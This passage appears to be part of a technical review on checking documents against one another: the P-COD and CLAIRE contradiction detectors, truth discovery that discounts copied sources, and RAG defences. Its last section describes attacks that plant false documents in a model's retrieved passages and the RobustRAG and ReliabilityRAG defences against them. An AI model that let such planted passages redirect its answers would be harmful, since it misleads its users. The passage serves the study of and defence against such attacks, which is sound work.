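Other papers still help when the text itself is wrong, whether from a misprint like the one above or a damaged file. Two of the papers in Romanov and colleagues' study were available only as scanned images, and the software that converted them to text corrupted the exponents. A model can read the converted text perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Comparison with similar papers is well suited to catching errors this large.

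Peer comparison can also select which papers to reread. Rereading all 10,000 papers five times takes 50,000 readings, but rereading only the roughly 1,060 that P-COD flags in the example above takes about 5,300. This reduction is worthwhile only if P-COD catches ordinary misreadings nearly as well as planted ones, which nobody has shown.

### How CLAIRE looks for a contradiction

CLAIRE is a search agent that works on written claims instead of numerical fields. It receives one atomic claim and the passage it came from, and can take four actions.

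- It can search Wikipedia, leaving out the article that contains the claim.
- It can ask for an explanation of an unfamiliar term, such as the tie-break rules in tennis.
- It can ask for a report that distinguishes people or things with similar names.
- It can report a contradiction.

The agent is instructed to keep searching after it finds supporting evidence. It can therefore find the table that dates the duke of Châtellerault's title to 1492, even after finding passages that date it to 1515. In the main experiments, each search returned 15 passages and the agent could take up to ten steps. A model with a separate prompt then reads the evidence and assigns an inconsistency score from 0 to 1.

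Searching and checking alternate because one result often suggests the next query. Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer stated that Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. Costa's own article gives his date of birth as February 1902, which makes him 34, so the claim can be refuted without a passage that mentions his age in that year.

Another contradiction appears only when three articles are read together. One dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second says that sentence is on a seal from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates the seal to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century.

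The report on similar names prevents false alarms. One claim gives 1859 as the birth year of Jonathan Browning, of the American gunmaking family, while another article gives 1805 for a gunmaker of the same name. They were father and son, so both dates can be right.

### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Semnani and colleagues used CLAIRE to estimate how common such contradictions are. They randomly sampled 700 atomic facts from a November 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. Across the whole encyclopedia, that range corresponds to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts.

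The paper gives the rate as "at least" 3.3% because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions among the other 656 facts. But the sample is small, so the cautious lower limit is 1.6%.

The same method produced the 4.0% rate for AmbigQA mentioned earlier. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported also had evidence against them elsewhere in Wikipedia. A system that found the opposing evidence and rejected such a claim would be marked wrong.

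The figures by subject are harder to interpret. Semnani and colleagues give 17.7% for history, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics, and treat these as inconsistency rates. But the overall rate is 3.3%, and even the figures for mathematics and technology, which they describe as markedly more reliable than other subjects, are well above it. The percentages may instead be each subject's share of the flagged facts, in which case they don't show that history articles are less reliable.

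### How well CLAIRE finds contradictions

To test CLAIRE and simpler methods, Semnani and colleagues built WIKICOLLIDE, a set of 955 Wikipedia facts that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent. Of these, 34.7% are inconsistent. The contradictions occurred naturally, which makes the set a much better test than synthetic errors.

The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of inconsistent facts that a system flags against the share of consistent facts it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. AUROC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Random scores would give 50%, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

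CLAIRE scored 75.1% on the 478 test facts, so it put about one pair in four in the wrong order. The table compares it with two simpler methods, one that retrieves passages once and judges them together, and one that judges each passage separately. All three methods use GPT-4o.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 75.1% | 69.3% | 69.6% |
| Passages judged together | 73.0% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
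| Passages judged separately | 72.2% | 67.0% | 70.2% |

Repeated searching raised CLAIRE's AUROC by only about two points over a single round of retrieval and did not improve its F1. A difference this small could be chance. Labelling every fact consistent would have given an accuracy of 59%. Current models are much better at searching than GPT-4o, so the gap may be wider with them.

WIKICOLLIDE may also be easier than Wikipedia as a whole. To avoid labelling thousands of consistent facts, the researchers first discarded those for which a simple search found no likely contradiction. Annotators then worked from evidence gathered by CLAIRE, reading an average of 21 passages before labelling a fact consistent. A contradiction that neither search could find would therefore be missing from the test or wrongly labelled consistent.

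Many of CLAIRE's false alarms came from missing context. It confused people with the same name, compared facts from different years, and treated rounding as an error. It also flagged different translations of one title, such as the Japanese album "DoriMusu 1" and its English name "Dreams 1". The instructions may have partly caused this last mistake, because one of their worked examples gives two translations of a song title an inconsistency score of about 0.8.

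People can dismiss many of these false alarms quickly, so CLAIRE may be more useful as an assistant than its scores suggest. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with a CLAIRE browser extension, and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident in their work.

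The result is promising, but the study was small. The researchers chose articles they already knew contained several contradictions, so an editor browsing ordinary pages would see a higher proportion of false alarms. One participant reported being "very annoyed" whenever the tool was wrong.

### Choosing between the two methods

| | P-COD | CLAIRE |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | A number extracted from a paper | A written claim |
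| What it compares this with | The same field in similar papers | Any passage its searches return |
| Work required | One extraction and one vector per paper, then arithmetic | Up to ten steps by a language model for each claim |
| What it tends to miss | Small errors, errors the similar papers share | Contradictions its searches don't reach |
| Likely false alarms | Correct but unusual results | Shared names, facts from different dates |

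P-COD takes far less computation for a large table of measurements. Once a model has extracted the values, comparing every pair among 10,000 papers takes about 50 million similarity calculations, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. But P-COD can only compare papers after the same field has been extracted from each. It can't compare claims about who discovered an alloy or why a treatment strengthens it.

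CLAIRE can handle such claims, but it costs more. The estimates above imply that Wikipedia contains roughly 2.4 billion facts, so checking them all at one cent each would cost about $24 million. Checking a model's output is much more practical because it takes one run per claim, so an answer with 18 claims needs 18 runs regardless of the size of the corpus.

CLAIRE is also better suited to catching small errors. Of the contradictions in WIKICOLLIDE, 54.7% are numerical, and 23.0% involve numbers that differ by only one unit, often in a date. P-COD would assign a deviation close to zero to a year that is off by one. But its tolerance of small differences is an advantage for measurements that naturally vary. Strengths of 538 and 541 MPa from two laboratories should not be flagged, but a strict entailment check might treat them as a contradiction.

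P-COD has a further weakness if the same model extracts every value. If the model regularly confuses tensile strength with yield strength, the stress at which a metal starts to deform permanently, it may make the same mistake with every paper in a cluster. The wrong values will then agree, and the one correct value may look like the outlier. Comparing values with validated peers, as Xie and colleagues describe, would avoid this, but it requires someone to validate those peers first.

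Neither team tested its system on the errors that language models make. CLAIRE should need little change to take claims from a model's answer as input, but its accuracy on them is unknown.

### Other corpus-level methods from 2026

A system that looks for contradictions anywhere in a corpus has to choose which claims to compare, because an entailment check on every pair would take too long. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a multi-document summarisation system that checks only likely pairs. These are claims with similar vectors that the system hasn't merged as equivalent, and claims that mention the same name or number.

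Two claims with similar vectors are about the same thing but may disagree, such as "30 killed" and "47 killed". The system therefore runs an entailment check before it merges two claims as equivalent. Removing this check cut merging precision from 90 to 71.

The rule about shared numbers could also bring in the journal's correction that doesn't name the alloy, because both the correction and the misprinted claim contain the number 940. The entailment check would still require identifying which table the correction refers to.

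*Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a wiki that a language model compiles from source documents. A program checks samples of related pages for conflicting dates, attributes or relations. Sampling reduces the work enough for the check to run regularly, but the check misses contradictions between pages outside the sample.

Another approach is to divide the reading among many agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents post short findings to a shared store and search one another's posts. The search ranks posts higher if other agents have built on them, and it returns only a few at a time, so the amount each agent reads doesn't grow with the size of the group.

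The system was tested on documentation from 16 software projects, including the Linux kernel. GPT-5.6 rewrote passages to create 20 contradictions in each project's documentation, half of them between different files. In one pair, a membership test works whenever the software can compute the answer, according to one page, but always produces an error, according to an altered page. In the harder version, with 320 passages per project, a single Claude-5-Sonnet agent found 10.6% of the contradictions and eight agents found 57.5%.

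This is a large improvement, but the scoring doesn't penalise false reports. It counts a contradiction as found if a reported pair includes the altered passage, whatever the other passage is. A program that grouped all 320 passages into 160 arbitrary pairs would therefore score 100%. The results show that sharing work helps the agents find altered passages, but they don't show how many false alarms a person would have to read.

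A corpus check can also compare text with a database. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) compared answers found in Wikipedia tables with answers from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. A language model turned each question into a Wikidata query. With the largest of three models, the two answers did not fully match in 61.4% of the cases where both sources gave an answer.

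The contradiction rate is well below the 61.4% mismatch rate. In 22.7% of cases, one source was more detailed or the answers reflected different dates. In the other 38.7%, the sources gave different answers, such as elevations of 22 and 10 metres for Dakar, which may refer to different points in the city. Some of these differences arose because the model wrote the wrong query. The smallest model produced mismatches in 68.4% of cases, so part of the apparent disagreement came from the checking system.

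*Time as Structure* (2026) gives a reason for caution about planted tests. Its detector for contradictions between legal documents found all five planted conflicts in the set used to develop it, with no false alarms. On a new set of four, it found only one, and repeating the extraction three times gave the same result. All three misses happened before the comparison began. In one case, the system never extracted the relevant event.

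## When agreement between documents is evidence of truth

P-COD and CLAIRE rest on the assumption that a statement that fits the other documents is more likely to be right than one that conflicts with them. How much more likely depends on how the documents came to agree.

### Copies and independent sources

Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and three sources each answer such questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.2³ = 0.008. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

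$$\frac{0.512}{0.512+0.008}\approx 98.5\%$$

If the second and third sources copied the first, they would agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so the probability stays at 80%. A reader who sees only the three matching statements can't tell which figure applies. Repeated answers from one model are more like copies than independent sources.

Many real sources fall between these extremes. Three laboratories might test their own samples of an alloy but calibrate their machines against the same faulty standard. For measurements with normally distributed errors of equal variance, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula from Clemen and Winkler for the number of independent sources that *k* related ones are worth:

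$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between any two sources' errors. If ρ is 0.5, ten papers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent papers, and adding more papers with the same correlation would never raise that number above two.

### Truth discovery

Database researchers have worked on this problem since before language models existed. *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007) posed the problem of finding the true facts when websites contradict one another. A program needs to know which sources are accurate to decide which facts are true, but it can't measure the sources' accuracy without already knowing the true facts. Truth discovery methods usually start with a guess, then alternate between updating their estimates of which sources are accurate and which facts are true.

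*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) also estimates which sources copied from others, as their earlier *Integrating Conflicting Data* did. Their example has five sources that list the employers of five database researchers. Only source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 both copied source 3, and source 5 added a mistake.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
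|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

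A majority vote gives the wrong answer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Giving accurate sources more weight doesn't help if the program estimates accuracy from the same vote. Source 3 agrees with the majority on all five researchers and source 1 on only two, so source 3 would get the higher weight even though it is less accurate. Dong and colleagues therefore check for copying between sources, starting in the first round.

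Their main clue to copying is shared mistakes. Accurate sources often agree because there is only one right answer, but independent sources rarely give the same wrong one. Suppose sources 3 and 4 are each right 40% of the time and each question has five equally likely wrong answers. If they worked independently, they would give the same wrong answer to 0.6 × 0.6 / 5, or about 7%, of questions. If source 4 copied 80% of its entries from source 3, the figure would be about 49%. Sources 3 and 4 share three wrong answers and two right ones and never differ. If copying and independence are considered equally likely at the start, Dong and colleagues' formula gives a probability of copying above 99.9%. Sources 1 and 2 share three answers, all correct, and the formula puts the probability that they are independent at about 92%.

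To choose between values, the method multiplies the evidence from each source. If source *S* has accuracy *A*(*S*) and there are *n* possible wrong answers, then the probability that value *v* is true satisfies

$$P(v)\;\propto\;\prod_{S\text{ gives }v}\left(\frac{n\,A(S)}{1-A(S)}\right)^{I(S)}$$

where *I*(*S*) is the probability that *S* provided the value independently. In the yes-or-no example, *n* is 1 and each independent source contributes a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three such sources give odds of 64 to 1, which is 98.5% again. A certain copy has *I*(*S*) = 0 and contributes a factor of 1, which changes nothing.

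Dong and colleagues tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 computer science books. They checked 100 books against the covers. A majority vote was right for 71% of these, weighting stores by accuracy gave 79%, and accounting only for copying gave 83%. Doing both, and treating similar author lists as partial agreement, gave 89%. The stores that others copied most were not especially reliable, and a vote among the top ten was right for only 58% of the books.

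Copying is harder to detect among scientific papers. The bookstore test compared only pairs of stores that listed at least ten of the same books, whereas two papers on an alloy may share a single measurement. Shared mistakes also can't reveal copying from a good source, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out. The copied claims will usually be right, but a program that misses the copying will assign them too high a probability, and any errors among them will seem to have independent support.

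Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) applied truth discovery to RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. Their system, RA-RAG, searches each source separately and has a model answer a set of test questions from each. It gives the sources equal weight at first, takes a vote on every question, and scores each source by how often it agrees with the winning answers. In the next vote, a source that agreed a fraction *w* of the time gets a weight of *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. The process repeats until the weights converge. Among five sources, one that agrees 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.5, so it can outvote three that agree 40% of the time and have a weight of 1 each.

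Hwang and colleagues report that RA-RAG beat plain RAG and simple voting when sources differed in reliability. But they built those sources from generated true and false documents, and the weights don't correct for copying. Three sites that republish one another would raise each other's scores, as sources 3, 4 and 5 do in the table.

### Whether models discount copies

Plain RAG has no program that estimates copying, so the model has to recognise it in the retrieved text. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how common copies are. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, at least 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches it examined were news agency stories, articles shared by papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces.

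They then gave four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The models had no other information about these people. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims. For the fourth column, the reports came with a note that they were all reprints of one agency story.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three reports in different words |
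|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, even with the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, and with the note it accepted none of the claims. But it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, although different wording doesn't show that reporters worked independently. When a note identified the reworded reports as versions of one story, it still accepted 36% of the claims.

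*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found a similar weakness with real web pages on disputed questions. Paraphrases of a single opposing document changed the answers of four models in 70% to 77% of cases, while distinct opposing documents did so in 63% to 68%. When an answer did change, though, it took slightly fewer distinct documents than paraphrases. Exact repetition may be less of a problem, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the tested models strongly discount it.

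One remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this on newer models with problems whose correct probabilities they could calculate. Two sources each issued three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if their errors were uncorrelated, 1.7 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3, and one if the reports were copies.

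When the reports' errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 problems, and their probabilities became less accurate because they discarded good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. The prompts specified how dependent the reports were, which an engineer with a folder of papers would have to estimate.

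Removing copies before the model reads them avoids relying on the model's judgement. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting claims into 15,084 real articles and keeping one report from each group of suspected copies. This cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for copies and 14% for rewrites. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and ten points for Llama 3.2.

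### When an outlier is an error

P-COD looks for disagreement instead of counting agreement, but its value depends on the same assumption. Suppose a model extracts 10,000 values and 5% are wrong. Suppose also that 60% of the wrong values look like outliers, as do 3% of the correct ones. The program flags 300 wrong values and 285 correct ones, so the probability that a flagged value is wrong is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.60}{0.05\times0.60+0.95\times0.03}\approx 51\%$$

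Among the 9,415 values it doesn't flag, 200 are wrong, or about 2%. About half of CLAIRE's flags on Wikipedia were also right.

The first figure falls quickly if more of the correct values are unusual. This happens in fields where methods vary or researchers are reporting many new results.

| Case | Values that are wrong | Correct values that look like outliers | Flagged values that are wrong | Unflagged values that are wrong | Values to check, of 10,000 |
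|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform field | 5% | 3% | 51% | 2.1% | 585 |
| Varied field | 5% | 10% | 24% | 2.3% | 1,250 |
| Many new findings | 5% | 20% | 14% | 2.6% | 2,200 |
| Uniform field, better extraction | 1% | 3% | 17% | 0.4% | 357 |

The error rate among unflagged values barely changes in the first three cases, but the person checking the flags has almost four times as much work. A better extraction model also makes each flag less likely to mark a real error, because there are fewer errors to find.

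Xie and colleagues acknowledge the problem. P-COD's precision was lowest in physics, at 66.7%, and they expect it to do worse wherever the groups of similar papers are small, sparse or varied in method. They suggest that experimental conditions could help separate errors from valid differences, and that the timing of results could help identify real advances, but leave both to future work.

Suppose a new heat treatment raises the alloy's strength from 540 to 900 MPa. P-COD should flag the first paper to report it. The engineer can open the paper and confirm that the model copied 900 correctly, but the older papers can't show whether the treated alloy is that strong, because they report tests of alloys without the treatment.

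A program that deletes outliers would remove this result, along with many others that researchers would most want to see. It would leave behind errors that resemble the accepted values. The dataset would therefore make the field look more settled than it is.

### When most documents are wrong

Independent sources can also share an error because they are all prone to the same mistake. Suppose each of three independent sources has only a 40% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question that invites a popular misconception. If all three agree, the probability that they are right falls to 0.064/(0.064 + 0.216), or about 23%, so their agreement is evidence against the answer. Falsehoods can also spread quickly among sources that are usually reliable. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) gives the example of Steve Jobs's premature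 obituary.

The majority of documents may also be out of date. When a standards body revises an alloy's rated strength, every earlier document gives the old figure, and for a while only one source gives the new one. Semnani and colleagues list outdated information among the causes of Wikipedia's contradictions. The method in *Data Fusion* covers only facts that don't change, such as a book's authors. For other facts, a corpus check must account for the documents' dates and for whether a recent page contains new information or repeats an old figure.

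On obscure subjects, passing a check against other documents may be weak evidence that a claim is true, because few documents exist that could contradict it. Suppose 20% of a model's claims are false, and the search never wrongly reports a contradiction. On a well-documented subject, the search might find contradicting text for 90% of the false claims, so only 2.4% of the claims that pass would be false. On a new alloy, it might find such text for only 10% of the false claims, so 18% of the claims that pass would be false, even though they would carry the same "no contradiction found" label.

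Text written by models is a newer source of false agreement. If a model invents a strength for the alloy and a website publishes the figure, a later search can return that page as support for it. Hwang and colleagues cite a report that the search product Perplexity had spread misinformation from AI-generated spam blogs. AI-generated pages can also look like separate sources when they reword the same text. When Metales and colleagues had three models each reword the same 200 news articles, their text-matching detector linked none of the rewrites to the originals.

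A second test, which measures how many of the names in a report are missing from an earlier one, separated most of these rewrites from independent reports. But it detected only 17% of the real articles that derived from a common source. Neither test can detect separate inventions that happen to agree, because in that case no article copied another.

### Answering from each document separately

Someone may also plant false documents. Plain RAG is vulnerable because the model reads all the retrieved documents together, so one planted passage can affect how it uses the others. Two defences have the model answer the question from each document separately before combining the answers. The debate method also starts this way, but its agents then read a combined answer that a planted document may have influenced.

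Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the first of these, RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. Suppose a search returns ten passages, one of them planted, and the other nine split six to three between two answers. The planted passage can add only one vote, so it can't change the result, whatever it contains. In general, the winning answer is safe if its lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

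Written answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps the common ones. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. With one planted passage among ten, a version using the small Mistral 7B model was guaranteed to answer 38% of questions about recent news correctly. Without a planted passage, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for plain RAG.

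The guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber planted ones, and it disappeared when five of the ten passages were planted. Calculating it also requires the correct answer and the honest passages, so Xiang and colleagues can do this only for test questions. A RobustRAG user doesn't learn whether a given answer is guaranteed.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses an entailment model to compare every pair of documents' answers, then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are the same size, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents, because it is harder to plant a page near the top of a search engine's results. The LLM then reads the chosen documents together, which preserves more detail than keywords do.

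On Natural Questions, with GPT-4o mini and ten documents per question, planting a document in the top position cut plain RAG's accuracy from 66.6% to 31.2% and ReliabilityRAG's from 66.0% to 59.6%. When the planted document was in last place, ReliabilityRAG's accuracy fell only to 65.4%.

Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set is very likely to contain no planted document if at most a fifth of the documents are planted, the search returns enough documents, and the entailment model rarely makes mistakes. The last condition is demanding. With ten documents, two of them planted, the theorem applies only if the entailment model wrongly reports a contradiction between honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. With 50 documents, ten of them planted, the limit is 1.25%. The guarantee therefore improves with more documents only if the entailment model meets the stricter limit. The model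 they used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, though comparing short answers may be easier.

The theorem also assumes that any contradiction between two honest documents is a mistake by the entailment model, but honest documents often disagree. If ten papers copied the misprinted 940 MPa and one measured 540, ReliabilityRAG would keep the ten and discard the correct one. The chosen set would contain no planted documents, as the theorem guarantees, but the answer would still be wrong. A program that first recognised the ten papers as copies would count one source for each figure, so neither figure would have a majority.
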